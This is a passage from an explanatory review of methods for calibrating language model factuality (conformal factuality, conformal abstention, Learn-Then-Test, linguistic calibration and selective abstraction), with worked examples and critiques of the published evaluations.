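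GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the starting levels are a poor guide to current models, but the test of the guarantee is still useful. Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset in half 1,000 times, chose the threshold on one half and measured correctness on the other. Average correctness was very close to the target, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each split had only 25 test inputs.

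In one example, shortening GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy removed the claims about his date and place of birth and his three nominations for a literary award. The shortened version kept his work for *The Globe and Mail*, his books and his teaching.

In another example, GPT-4 had to calculate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It correctly found that the first and last terms equal i, but it also gave i for the middle term, which equals −i. The method removed the wrong step and left a partial solution, i + i⁻²⁵ + i, for the reader to finish.

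Removing a step can leave later steps without support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a later method that maps which claims follow from which and keeps the remaining argument coherent, though it assumes that the developer knows these dependencies. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) proposes applying the threshold while the model generates the text, so that it produces a complete answer from high-confidence claims. The paper reports that this gives more useful outputs than removing claims afterwards, especially when the claims depend heavily on one another.

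### When the only claim is the answer

Removing claims doesn't help much when the whole answer is a single claim. If a model says that Lincoln was born in Louisville, the procedure can either keep that claim or remove it and answer "I don't know". It can't produce "in Kentucky", because the model never stated that separately. Jiang and colleagues make this objection to claim removal for short answers. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem allows "in Kentucky" as a weaker output, but some other procedure has to write it.

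With only one claim, conformal factuality becomes a rule for abstention. An output with no claim counts as correct, so the guarantee says that the model will answer wrongly on at most a share α of all questions. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, developed such a rule for Gemini Pro. The confidence score is the number of further samples, out of ten, that agree with the model's main answer. The model declines if the score is below a threshold, which is the lowest one that satisfies

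(wrong answers given in calibration + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new question as one the model answered wrongly. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the rule allows up to nine wrong answers. This matches the earlier procedure, because the 90th smallest of 99 scores has nine scores above it.

The rule applies *conformal risk control*, a generalisation of split conformal prediction. This method can limit the average of many kinds of loss (a measure of how bad an output is), as long as more caution never increases the loss on any question. Abstention meets this condition because raising the threshold can remove wrong answers but never add them.

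The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. For example, the hypothetical model from the discussion of declining, which got 71 of 100 questions right, answered 75 questions and got 12 wrong with a confidence threshold of 0.5. If α is 0.15, this threshold passes, since 13/101 is 0.129. Including the next 15 answers, of which 9 were wrong, would give 22/101, or 0.218, which is too high. If the developer therefore chooses 0.5, the model answers 12% of all questions wrongly, which is within the limit, but 16% of the answers users receive are wrong.

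Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used 4,000 puzzles in their experiments about when a person could have visited a certain place. With a limit of 10% and 3,200 calibration puzzles, one version of the rule declined 11.7% of the test puzzles and answered 8.2% wrongly, so about 9.3% of the answers it gave were wrong. Rules that used the probability of the whole answer instead of agreement did considerably worse on these puzzles, where some answers are long. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two kinds of score performed about equally well.

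The guarantee also depends on how someone judges whether an answer is wrong. When Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked 100 of the puzzle answers by hand, they found that a common measure of word overlap had misjudged 45 of them and a language model had misjudged 4. They calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the rate measured with the language model.

Xu and colleagues argue that users care about the error rate among the answers they receive, since they can see for themselves when a model declines. They therefore use Bayes' rule, which gives

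share right among answers given = share of right answers kept × overall accuracy ÷ answer rate.

For the hypothetical model with a threshold of 0.5, this is (63/71) × 0.71 ÷ 0.75 = 0.84. Xu and colleagues replace the quantities in this formula with bounds or estimates from the calibration set. With their own confidence score, based on how a model's internal representations change from layer to layer, 75% of the answers given were right on average over six datasets, a higher share than with the other scores they tried. Their proof treats the accuracy on the calibration set as the exact probability of being right on a new question, but it is only an estimate, so the bound is less secure than the ones above.

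### When more caution can increase the error rate

The error rate among the answers given doesn't always fall as the threshold rises. Suppose some of a model's most confident answers are common misconceptions. With a threshold of 0.75, it might answer 60 questions and get 6 wrong, an error rate of 10%. With a threshold of 0.9, it might answer 40 and get 5 wrong, a rate of 12.5%. The higher threshold prevents one error but withholds 19 right answers.

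Less specific answers written by a language model can have the same problem. A model might turn "born in Kentucky", which is true of Lincoln, into "born in the Deep South", which is vaguer and false. This is one reason Jiang and colleagues chose *Learn-Then-Test*, a method that works even when more caution doesn't reduce errors.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) separately tests the hypothesis that each candidate threshold is unsafe, meaning that its true error rate is above the target. The developer measures the threshold's error rate on the calibration set and calculates a *p-value*, an upper bound on the probability of measuring an error rate that low if the threshold were unsafe. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe.

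A simple p-value comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average is likely to stray from its true value. If the observed error rate is below the target, then

p = exp(−2n × (target − observed)²),

and otherwise p = 1. Suppose the target error rate is 0.40, the calibration set has 500 examples, and the developer accepts a 10% risk of choosing an unsafe threshold. If the observed error rate is 0.34, the difference is 0.06, and

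p = exp(−2 × 500 × 0.06²) = exp(−3.6) ≈ 0.027.

This is below 0.1, so the threshold passes. If the observed error rate is 0.37, then

p = exp(−2 × 500 × 0.03²) = exp(−0.9) ≈ 0.41,

and the threshold fails, even though 0.37 is below the target. The true rate could easily be above 0.40, with a lucky calibration set accounting for the difference. With 500 examples, a threshold passes a single test only if its observed error rate is about 0.352 or lower.

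Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one will pass by chance. If a developer tested 20 unsafe thresholds independently and each had a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The *Bonferroni correction* prevents this by dividing the permitted chance of passing any unsafe threshold by the number of tests. If the permitted chance is 10% and there are five thresholds, each must have a p-value of at most 0.1/5 = 0.02 to pass.

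*Fixed-sequence testing* is often less strict. Before looking at the calibration data, the developer orders the thresholds, usually from the most cautious to the least. Each test uses the full level of 0.1, and testing stops at the first failure. The table shows both corrections for five levels of caution, each with 500 examples.

| Level of caution | Observed error | p-value | Bonferroni | Fixed sequence |
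|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 0.28 | below 0.001 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 0.31 | below 0.001 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.027 | Fail | Pass |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.41 | Fail | Fail, so testing stops |
| 1 | 0.42 | 1 | Fail | Not tested |

The least cautious level the developer can use is 4 with the Bonferroni correction and 3 with fixed-sequence testing, which allows more specific answers.

Fixed-sequence testing needs no further correction because it can't pass any unsafe level without passing the first unsafe one in the order. The chance of that is at most 10%, however many levels follow. This holds for any order chosen in advance. A poor order only makes the result less useful, because an early failure ends the search before it reaches the good levels. If the developer doesn't know where those levels are, the search can start from several points, with the permitted risk divided among them.

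With at least 90% probability, all the levels that pass have true error rates of 0.40 or less. The developer can therefore choose any of them, even after using the same data to compare how useful their answers are. If no level passes, the developer has to accept a higher target error rate, collect more examples or improve the model.

To control the error rate among the answers given, the developer can test each threshold on only the calibration questions that the model answers at that threshold. A strict threshold then leaves fewer questions to test on. If the model answers 100 of the 500 questions, the observed error rate must be about 11 percentage points below the target to pass a single test at the 0.1 level, compared with about 5 points if it answers all 500.

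Much of this margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is easy to calculate but loose. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend a tighter version, the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, which is about 0.01 for the observed error rate of 0.34 and about 0.25 for 0.37. Level 3 would then pass even with the Bonferroni correction, but level 2 would still fail.

Conformal risk control needs a much smaller margin. If more caution could never increase the loss, its rule would accept level 2, which made 185 errors on 500 examples, because (185 + 1)/(500 + 1) is about 0.371, below the limit of 0.40. But it limits only the average error rate over all possible calibration sets, so a particular set may give a threshold whose true error rate is above 0.40. Learn-Then-Test limits the chance of this to 10%. Learn-Then-Test also makes a slightly stronger assumption about the data, that the examples are independent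 draws from the same distribution.

Two papers extend conformal risk control to losses that can rise as a model becomes more cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof of the guarantee depends on stability, roughly meaning that adding one example to the calibration set has little effect on the loss at the chosen threshold. A developer who can estimate this effect can allow for it when setting the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead limits how far the average loss can exceed the target.

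## Conformal linguistic calibration

Conformal linguistic calibration, which Jiang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, is a procedure for writing vaguer claims, such as "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" in place of "Lincoln was born in Louisville". Removing claims can't make this kind of change. The procedure samples many answers to a question, groups similar ones into increasingly large sets, and writes a claim to cover each set. Learn-Then-Test then determines how large the set has to be.

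### A claim as a set of possible worlds

Philosophers use "possible world" for a complete way things might be. A claim is true in some possible worlds and false in others, and someone who makes the claim is committed to the actual world being one where it is true. "The largest US city is Los Angeles" commits the speaker to a fairly small set of worlds, while "The largest US city is on the coast" commits the speaker to a larger set that also includes the worlds where the answer is New York. "I don't know" rules out no worlds, so abstention is the least specific answer.

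Jiang and colleagues fit confidence markers into this picture by drawing on the logic of necessity and possibility that Saul Kripke developed around 1960. In Kripke's logic, "necessarily c" is true if c holds in every world accessible from the current one, and "possibly c" is true if c holds in at least one. Jaakko Hintikka adapted this to belief in 1961 by letting the accessible worlds be those a person finds plausible. Jeremy Goodman added degrees of confidence in 2024 by arranging the worlds in nested *spheres*, a structure he took from David Lewis. The innermost sphere contains the worlds most like the one the person is in. The person is confident to degree d in whatever holds in every world of the smallest sphere to which they give a probability above d.

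Suppose someone gives Los Angeles a 50% chance of being the largest US city, New York 30% and Chicago 20%, and the New York worlds are the next closest after the Los Angeles ones. At a confidence level of 40%, the smallest sufficient sphere contains only the Los Angeles worlds, so the person can name Los Angeles. At 70%, the sphere must also include the New York worlds, so the person can say only that the city is on the coast. At 90%, it must include the Chicago worlds too, and even "on the coast" is too specific.

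"Possibly Los Angeles" is true if the answer is Los Angeles in at least one accessible world, and it leaves the other worlds open. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues call linguistic calibration a form of "soft abstention". They propose replacing the hedged claim with a plain statement that is true in every accessible world. In their example, the model says "a coastal city" instead of "possibly Los Angeles", which is true whether the question is about population (New York) or area (Sitka, in Alaska).

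The replacement leaves out the leading candidate, though. "Possibly Los Angeles" names it, while "a coastal city" fits Los Angeles, New York and Miami equally well. Someone who has to pick one city would learn more from the marker, even though this guess is wrong. Markers and vaguer claims are therefore not interchangeable, even though the possible-worlds account puts them on one scale of commitment.

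On this account, a good vaguer claim b *describes* a set of worlds V, meaning that b is true in every world in V and false in every world outside it. The second condition excludes trivial answers. For example, if V contains only the worlds where the largest US city is Los Angeles or New York, "The largest US city is a city" doesn't describe V, because it is also true in the worlds where the largest city is Chicago.

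Weaker claims therefore describe larger sets. Suppose b₁ describes V₁, b₂ describes V₂, and b₁ implies b₂. In every world in V₁, b₁ is true, so b₂ is true as well. Since b₂ is true only in V₂, every world in V₁ is also in V₂. Mohri and Hashimoto's entailment sets are nested in the same way, but each one starts from a sentence, whereas Jiang and colleagues start from a set and look for a sentence that describes it.

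### From 100 samples to a series of claims

Nobody can list possible worlds, so the procedure uses a model's sampled answers in their place. It has four steps for each question:

1. Sample 100 answers from the model.
2. Group the answers by meaning and count the samples in each group.
3. Start with the largest group and add the others gradually, most similar first. This gives nested sets Z₁ ⊂ Z₂ ⊂ Z₃ and so on. Write M(Z) for the number of samples in a set.
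4. Have a language model write a claim for each set, so that b₁ covers Z₁, b₂ covers Z₂, and so on.

Conformal methods for classification usually add the most probable candidates first, whereas step 3 starts with those closest to the most common answer. Jiang and colleagues explain this choice with the question of when Brexit happened. If the most common answer is 2020 and the others are 2016 and 2019, the procedure adds 2019 first because it is closer to 2020, even if more samples gave 2016.

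Suppose 45 samples gave 2020, 35 gave 2016 and 20 gave 2019. Adding answers by frequency produces {2020, 2016}, but any natural phrase that covers both years, such as "between 2016 and 2020", also covers 2019. Adding them by similarity produces {2020, 2019}, which is easy to describe, but similar answers may bring in fewer samples. If a set must contain at least 75 samples, the two most frequent years are enough, with 80, but the two most similar years have only 65, so adding by similarity requires all three.

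Jiang and colleagues found that the usual numerical representations of text often misrepresent distances in space, time and quantity, so they ask a language model which answers are most alike. Their prompt includes an example in which the poet William Butler Yeats is compared with Agatha Christie, Benjamin Franklin and Napoleon. The example picks Christie as the closest match because she and Yeats were both writers. Another judge might have picked Franklin, who also wrote, so the similarity ranking depends partly on which features the model uses to compare the answers.

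Adding one group at a time would require too many calls to the model. The procedure therefore aims for sets of about 20, 30, 40 samples and so on up to 100, and estimates how many groups it needs to reach the next target τ:

groups to add = ⌈(τ − M(Z)) × remaining groups ÷ remaining samples⌉.

If a set has 42 samples and the other 58 are spread over 29 groups, the remaining groups average 2 samples each. To reach 50, the procedure requires 8/2 = 4 more groups.

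In step 4, when Jiang and colleagues gave the language model a set of answers to summarise, it often ignored the false ones. They solved this by presenting the set as the belief of a person who may be mistaken. The prompt describes a respondent who thinks that some answers could be correct and others are definitely wrong. Without correcting the respondent, the model has to write a vaguer claim based on what the possible answers share and the rejected ones lack. In the worked example, the respondent thinks that the best footballer of all time is Pelé, Maradona or Messi, but not Ronaldo, Zidane or Cruyff, and the resulting claim is that the best player comes from South America.

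Asking for a feature that the rejected answers lack puts the second condition for describing a set into practice, but it works less well as the set grows. Once the set includes every sampled answer, no rejected answers remain, and only the model's judgement prevents a trivial claim.

The Yiddish singer Pepi Litman's birthplace provides a real example of the results.

| Claim, from most to least specific | Grade |
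|---|---|
| Kyiv | Wrong |
| A major cultural and historical centre in central or eastern Ukraine | Wrong |
| A major cultural and historical centre of Ukraine | Right |

The second claim no longer names the city, but it is still false. A method that always made answers one step less specific would not have corrected this one.

### One threshold for all questions

To choose between the claims, the developer sets a threshold λ, a number of samples from 1 to 100. For each question, the model gives the claim for the smallest set that contains at least λ samples. With λ = 60, the model keeps an answer on which 72 samples agree. If only 31 samples agree on the leading answer to another question, the model widens that answer until the set contains at least 60. The same threshold can therefore leave some answers unchanged and make others very vague.

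The loss is 1 if the claim is inadmissible (it conflicts with the reference answer) and 0 if it is admissible. Jiang and colleagues print these values the other way round, which would make the procedure limit the share of admissible claims. Let R(λ) be the average loss over new questions. Learn-Then-Test uses the calibration questions to select values of λ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every selected value has R(λ) no greater than a chosen limit ε. Jiang and colleagues use the Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value, the tighter of the two described above.

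Conformal linguistic calibration needs Learn-Then-Test because a vaguer claim written by a language model can be false even when the more specific one is true. Because the test is run on the finished claims, the guarantee holds even if the earlier steps are poor. If the grouping is noisy or a claim leaves out some of the answers it should cover, the calibration questions will have more errors and the procedure will need a higher λ, which makes the answers vaguer.

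The limit applies to the average over all questions, not to each level of confidence separately. If all 100 samples for one question give the same false answer, that answer stays the same at every λ. To meet a strict limit, the procedure must offset such errors by widening answers to other questions.

### Results on SimpleQA and Natural Questions

Jiang and colleagues tested the procedure on samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. They used GPT-4o, a much stronger model from the same year, to produce the less specific claims. The questions came from SimpleQA, whose creators chose questions that GPT-4 had trouble with, and from Natural Questions, a collection of Google users' queries. In their earlier preprint, Jiang and colleagues report using 4,289 questions from Natural Questions and splitting each dataset equally between calibration and testing.

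On both datasets, factuality on the test questions stayed within the guaranteed limit but close to it, and rose as answers became less specific. This confirms that the calibration worked on questions from the same source. Jiang and colleagues also take the closeness to the limit as a sign that the method avoids trivially true answers.

An error rate close to the limit doesn't show that a system's answers are informative. If the limit is 60%, a system that answers 60 of 100 questions falsely and the other 40 with "somewhere on Earth" is exactly at the limit, although none of its true answers is informative. How close the error rate comes to the limit depends mainly on the number of calibration questions. Half of SimpleQA is 2,163 questions, and with that many, even the simple Hoeffding test at the 10% level requires an observed error rate only about 2.3 percentage points below the limit.

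The guarantees on SimpleQA were also weak in absolute terms. In the preprint, the error limits ranged from 95% down to 55%, so even the strictest one allowed more than half of the answers to be wrong. The proceedings paper has graphs but no table of scores, and the scale for SimpleQA is marked from 10% to 50%. Even the vaguest claims therefore seem to have been wrong on roughly half of the questions. For Natural Questions, the marks run from 30% to 70%. When Llama doesn't know a fact, all of its sampled answers can easily be wrong, and a claim that describes them well will then exclude the truth.

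Drawing more samples would help only slowly. Over 500 questions, Jiang and colleagues found an average of 8.7 distinct answers in 20 samples, 13.7 in 40, 17.8 in 60 and 24.5 in 100. They conclude that 20 samples are enough for effective calibration, though 100 allow finer control. New answers were still appearing, however, at about one for every six samples between the 60th and the 100th.

### Is the comparison with abstention fair?

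On SimpleQA, the new method had much higher factuality than an abstaining model, which used the same 100 samples and declined to answer when too few of them gave the most common answer. Using the same samples is a good design because neither method has better information about its uncertainty. But the comparison also requires a way to match degrees of abstention to degrees of vagueness.

Jiang and colleagues match the two methods by percentage, comparing a model that declines p% of the questions with one whose claims cover, on average, p% of the samples. (In one sentence they write that the abstaining model answers p% of the questions, but that contradicts their remark that both methods convey little when p is high.) The match is reasonable at both ends of the scale. When p is close to zero, neither method changes the original answers, and when it is close to 100%, the abstaining model answers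 almost nothing and the other makes its vaguest claims.

Between these ends, the two percentages measure different things, so equal percentages don't mean that the two methods give up equal amounts of information. If the leading answer to every question has 70 samples, a threshold of 50 leaves every answer unchanged, while declining 50% of the questions discards half the answers. If every leading answer has only 5 samples, the same threshold makes all the answers vague, while the abstaining model still gives half of them in full.

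The measure of factuality also hides a difference in the number of errors. It counts only the questions that a model answers, and the new method answers all of them. Suppose that at 50%, the abstaining model is right on 24% of the questions it answers and the new method on 40%. These are the results for every 100 questions:

| Method | True answers | False answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 12, all fully specific | 38 | 50 |
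| Less specific answers | 40, many of them vague | 60 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, since the published results are only in graphs, but they show that the method with the higher factuality can give many more false answers. A user who loses a lot from each false answer might prefer the abstaining model here, while one who can make good use of a vague answer might prefer the other.

Jiang and colleagues also observe that abstention became unstable when the model declined most of the questions. Some of this instability is probably due to chance. A model that declines 99% of 2,163 test questions answers about 22. If its true accuracy were 25%, its measured accuracy would have a standard error of 9 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point over the full set.

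One part of the result holds despite these objections. Abstention can raise factuality only if the confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones, and on questions as hard as SimpleQA's, Llama is rarely confident and rarely right. Widening an answer still helps whenever the truth is close to the model's guesses, as with Litman's birthplace, even if the model is equally unsure about every question.

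A fairer test would compare the two methods on a score that rewards specificity and penalises errors, as Ellinger and Groh's main score does. It could also include a model that makes its answers less specific up to a set limit and declines to answer beyond it. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this combination, but their procedure allows it, and it would avoid answers so vague that they are no more useful than declining.

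### What it means to beat GPT-4o

Jiang and colleagues report that their method lets a small model outperform GPT-4o in factuality on SimpleQA by answering less specifically. GPT-4o's published accuracy on that test is 38.2%. The lower specificity is essential to understanding this claim, because the grading rules are very generous to vague answers.

The automated grader marks each answer as consistent, inconsistent or not attempted. Under its instructions, "Living thing" and "Something" are both consistent with the reference answer "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" is consistent for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. An answer that lists several possibilities passes if any of them is right, and so does an answer that could be right on some interpretation. A program that replied "Something" to every question could therefore score higher than GPT-4o.

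These rules also fit poorly with the possible-worlds account. On that account, "Something" and "I don't know" are the same answer because both leave every possibility open, but the grader counts the first as a success and the second as no attempt. The instructions also contradict themselves in one case. When the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, an early example marks "Malia" as inconsistent because it leaves out Sasha, but a later rule requires the grader to accept "Malia" when the reference has two names.

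The method's actual answers are more informative than "Something", but the comparison with GPT-4o is still uneven, because GPT-4o had to name a city while the combined system could name a country. GPT-4o also helped to write the winning answers. Llama proposed Kyiv and the other candidates, and GPT-4o described what they had in common. GPT-4o's knowledge of the right answer might also have influenced its wording, despite the instruction not to correct the respondent. The manual check described below tested whether the claims fit their sets, but not whether they were biased towards the right answer.

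The comparison shows that a weak model's guesses often contain true information at a coarser level, and that a stronger model can state it. It doesn't show that Llama knows more than GPT-4o. To test that, Jiang and colleagues would have needed to apply the same procedure to GPT-4o's own samples and compare the two models at equal specificity. The 38.2% is also no longer a high score, since Gemini 3 Pro reached 71% with ordinary answers in tests by Kalai and colleagues.

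### How informative and how accurate are the vaguer claims?

To show that the gains in factuality come at the expense of detail, Jiang and colleagues measured how surprising each claim is to someone who knows only the question. Their score is

information = −log Pr(claim | what the question already reveals).

A separate model estimates the probability after another model has replaced people's names with "PersonX", so that the estimate reflects how common such a fact is and not what the estimator learned about the person in training. If "PersonX was born in Kyiv" had a probability of 1 in 500 and "PersonX was born in Ukraine" 1 in 100, their scores using natural logarithms would be 6.2 and 4.6.

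On both datasets, the average score fell steadily as λ rose, while factuality increased, so the developer can use λ to trade one for the other in small steps. Improbable claims score high whether or not they are useful, but a steady fall is what one would expect if the claims were really becoming broader.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the procedure with a simple prompt that asks for a less specific answer. With the simple prompt, the score did not fall smoothly, and the rewritten answers quickly lost most of their information. In the preprint, they mention answers that shrink to "someone". However, the small Llama model wrote the answers for the simple prompt, while GPT-4o wrote those for the full procedure, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of sampling and nested sets from the benefit of a model that writes better. GPT-4o with the simple prompt would have been the natural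 control.

One of the researchers also checked by hand whether each claim described its set of answers. The sample had 11 questions of each of five types: dates, numbers, places, people and others. For each question, the researcher marked which of the sampled answers fit the claim. Precision was 0.81, so about a fifth of the answers that fit a claim were not in its set. Recall was 0.91, so about a tenth of the answers in the sets did not fit their claims.

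The two kinds of mistake have different effects. Covering extra answers makes a claim vaguer than it needs to be. Missing an answer can make a claim false when the missing answer is the truth. This is a small check by someone who had helped to design the method, and it left out two questions about people because the claims were too subjective to judge. One of those claims depended on whether a surname was "traditional". Such claims are a weakness of the method as well as a problem for the annotator, since a reader can't easily tell what they rule out. (An appendix gives the number of questions as 50, while the main text implies 53.)

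### Training a model to rewrite claims directly

The full procedure needs 100 samples and many calls to a language model for every question. To avoid this, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to rewrite a claim in one step. The training data came from the full procedure and included 2,042 examples from SimpleQA and 1,728 from Natural Questions. Each example paired a claim and a required confidence level with the rewritten claim at the matching λ. The model learned to follow requests to make a claim less specific until it "would guess" that the claim is true, or until it is "somewhat confident", "confident" or "certain".

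They trained three versions. The first learned only from the examples. The second had further training on pairs of rewritings, in which the preferred answer was always the one at the right λ. The third combined both kinds of training in a single stage. They also tested the original Llama model with the same request.

Jiang and colleagues tested the models on biographies, which the training data did not include. They split each biography into atomic claims, rewrote every claim, and measured the share that Wikipedia supported. This measure, FActScore, comes from a 2023 paper by Sewon Min and colleagues. All three trained versions raised the score, and they followed the requested level of confidence better than the original model, which did not respond to it consistently.

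The published examples show what the higher scores consist of. They are slightly shortened here.

| Original claim | "Somewhat confident" | "Confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Tadashi Imai died in 1999 | He died between the 1960s and 2000 | The date of his death is uncertain or not known |
| Kadegaon is in the Kolhapur district | Unchanged | It is in a district of Maharashtra, India |
| Carl Rackemann played 10 one-day internationals | The number is between 0 and 143 | The number is a positive integer |
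| Tim Whitnall was born on 12 May 1954 | He was born on some date in a wide range, or the date is unsure | No information about his birthdate is available |
| Zia Fatehabadi used the *radif* (a repeated refrain) in his ghazals | The *radif* in his ghazals is a traditional element of Urdu poetry | The *radif* is a traditional feature of Urdu ghazals |

The first two rows contain good results. Imai, a Japanese film director, died in 1991, so the middle version replaces a false claim with a true one that is still somewhat informative. "A district of Maharashtra" is a sensible generalization of the district's name. The model also left some claims unchanged at the lower levels and changed others a lot, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as adapting to the difficulty of each claim.

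Other rewritings are true only because they contain almost no information. One is that a player has played a positive number of one-day internationals, which is true of anyone who has played in one. The claim about Fatehabadi becomes a statement about poetry that no longer mentions him. At the lowest level of confidence, the model changed Whitnall's birthday to "the 12th of a month in 1954", which drops the month but keeps the day, although someone who has forgotten the month seldom remembers the day. At the highest, it replaced the birthday with a statement that no information was available. Unlike "I don't know", which would have been true, this is a new claim about the world and may well be false.

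FActScore can reward empty claims, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to limit this by checking only claims that passed a filter they had developed in earlier work to select informative ones. But they didn't measure how much information the rewritten biographies kept, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rewrites like the one for Kadegaon and how much from ones like "a positive integer".

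The trained rewriters also lack the full procedure's guarantee. Learn-Then-Test chose the values of λ for claims written from 100 samples, on short questions. The rewriter receives one claim and no samples, and it works on a different kind of text, so "confident" in the request doesn't correspond to any tested error rate. To restore a guarantee, a developer would have to recalibrate the rewriter's levels on biographies with known facts.

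## Long answers: removing uncertain claims or making them less specific

A biography contains too many claims for one decision to suit them all. In tests by Goren and colleagues, biographies by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had about 50 atomic claims on average, and those by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from the same company, had about 70. If each of 50 claims has a 98% chance of being true and errors are independent, the biography has only a 36% chance of containing no errors (0.98⁵⁰). A model that declines whenever a text probably contains an error would withhold the biography, even though about 49 of its claims are true.

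Removing doubtful claims, as Mohri and Hashimoto's method does, keeps the rest of the text but still deletes reliable details within those claims. If only the day of someone's birth is in doubt, the year is removed too. *Selective abstraction*, which Goren and colleagues propose, replaces a doubtful claim with a less specific one and removes the claim only if no version is certain enough.

### A ladder for each doubtful claim

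The model that wrote the answer also edits it:

1. It splits the answer into atomic claims that a reader can understand separately. "Einstein was a German-born theoretical physicist" becomes "Einstein was born in Germany" and "Einstein was a theoretical physicist".
2. It rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a ladder of weaker versions. Each step widens the detail the model is least sure of by as little as possible, and the ladder ends when the next step would be trivial.
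4. It rates every version on the ladder, taking the original claim's rating as a starting point.
5. It keeps the most specific version that reaches the threshold, or drops the claim if none does.
6. It writes a new text from the claims that remain.

Suppose a model rates "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland" at 70, "born in Poland" at 88 and "born in Europe" at 97. A threshold of 60 keeps the claim about Warsaw, 80 reduces it to "born in Poland", 95 reduces it to "born in Europe", and 99 removes it.

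The ladders mostly work as intended. Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps by hand and found that 560 were less specific than the previous step and followed from it. Another 15 changed a different part of the claim, and 7 did not follow from the previous step.

Unlike conformal linguistic calibration, this method needs no repeated samples, but it depends on the model's ratings of its own claims. For gpt-oss-120b's biographies, these ratings had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.69 for the best score based on token probabilities. A third score, the probability that the model answers "true" when asked whether a claim is true or false, had an AUROC of only 0.35, which is worse than chance.

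The published examples include both good and bad edits. In gpt-oss-120b's account of the 1967 Marburg virus outbreak, a fatality rate of "at least 20%" became a "double-digit" rate, and the monkeys' stated origin changed from Uganda to Africa. With a threshold of 98, the share of unsupported claims fell from 26% to 6%, and the text kept 47% of its information.

Editing worked less well on a biography of the film director George Cukor written by the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The original credited him with *The Diary of Anne Frank* (1959), which George Stevens directed. With a threshold of 75, this became "In the 1950s he directed The Diary of Anne Frank", so the edit made the correct year less specific and kept the false credit. With a threshold of 98, the edit replaced a false date of death with the statement that Cukor was "an older adult" at the end of his life. At that threshold, the text had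 lost 82% of its information, and 17% of its claims were still unsupported.

A high threshold also can't remove an error to which the model assigned high confidence. Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote that the Oakland Raiders chose the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey 14th in the 2009 draft. He was the seventh pick, but the claim was kept even at a threshold of 99.

### Is weakening better than removing?

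Goren and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.2, the two gpt-oss models, and two sizes of Qwen3. The prompts were 183 biography requests from FActScore and 76 questions, two on each of 38 subjects, from LongFact, a benchmark for long factual answers. An automated checker searched Wikipedia and counted any claim it found no support for as an error, so some of the counted errors are true claims that Wikipedia doesn't mention.

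For each method with an adjustable threshold, they plotted the error rate against retained information, measured by how far each claim narrows down the people or things it could describe. A smaller area under this curve means fewer errors for the same amount of information. The table shows how much smaller the area was with selective abstraction than with two alternatives: removing every claim below the threshold, and having the model rewrite each such claim freely, without a ladder.

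| Model | Removal, FActScore | Removal, LongFact | Free rewriting, FActScore | Free rewriting, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.61% | 10.65% | 17.28% | 13.62% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.26% | 20.40% | −0.36% | 7.59% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.81% | 13.95% | 11.31% | 12.19% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.22% | 11.25% | 3.11% | 2.97% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.47% | 9.93% | 4.34% | 5.06% |
| Average | 20.68% | 13.24% | 7.13% | 8.28% |

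Selective abstraction beat removal in all ten comparisons. The result doesn't depend on self-reported confidence. When both methods used token probabilities instead for gpt-oss-120b's biographies, the improvement was 26.8%, almost the same as with self-reported confidence.

The smaller margins over free rewriting suggest that much of the benefit comes from weakening claims by any method, and less from using the ladder. The two sets of margins aren't strictly comparable, though, because each covers only the range of retained information that both methods reached. The one loss, on gpt-oss-120b's biographies, is effectively a tie, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.10% to 2.39%.

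These intervals are probably too narrow because they come from resampling individual claims, as if 50 claims about one person were as informative as 50 claims about different people. The interval for gpt-oss-20b's biographies also looks wrong, since it is published as 16.38% to 22.96% but the improvement over free rewriting is 11.31%.

Percentage improvements also don't show how many errors remain. On biographies, GPT-5.2's area (multiplied by 100) fell by 35.61%, from 11.64 to 7.49. The area for gpt-oss-120b fell by a smaller percentage but a much larger absolute amount, from 60.43 to 44.56, and its biographies were still very unreliable.

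The other five alternatives each produce a single text rather than a curve:

- asking the model to revise its whole answer by removing or weakening what it is unsure of
- repeating that revision up to four times
- asking for a suitable level of detail from the start
- combining five sampled answers with DRAG
- *chain-of-verification*, in which the model drafts an answer and then checks it

When the methods retained the same amount of information, selective abstraction had a lower average error rate than each of the others. Revising the whole answer once came closest, with an error rate 11 percentage points higher on FActScore and 4 points higher on LongFact. It did 2 points better than selective abstraction for gpt-oss-20b on LongFact and tied with it for GPT-5.2.

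To test whether a prompt could give the same control as a ladder more simply, Goren and colleagues also put the threshold into two of the prompts, telling the model to include only what it was at least 10%, 50% or 90% confident about. The two gpt-oss models in this test produced texts with similar error rates and amounts of information at all three levels, so asking them for more caution had little effect.

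### What the editing costs

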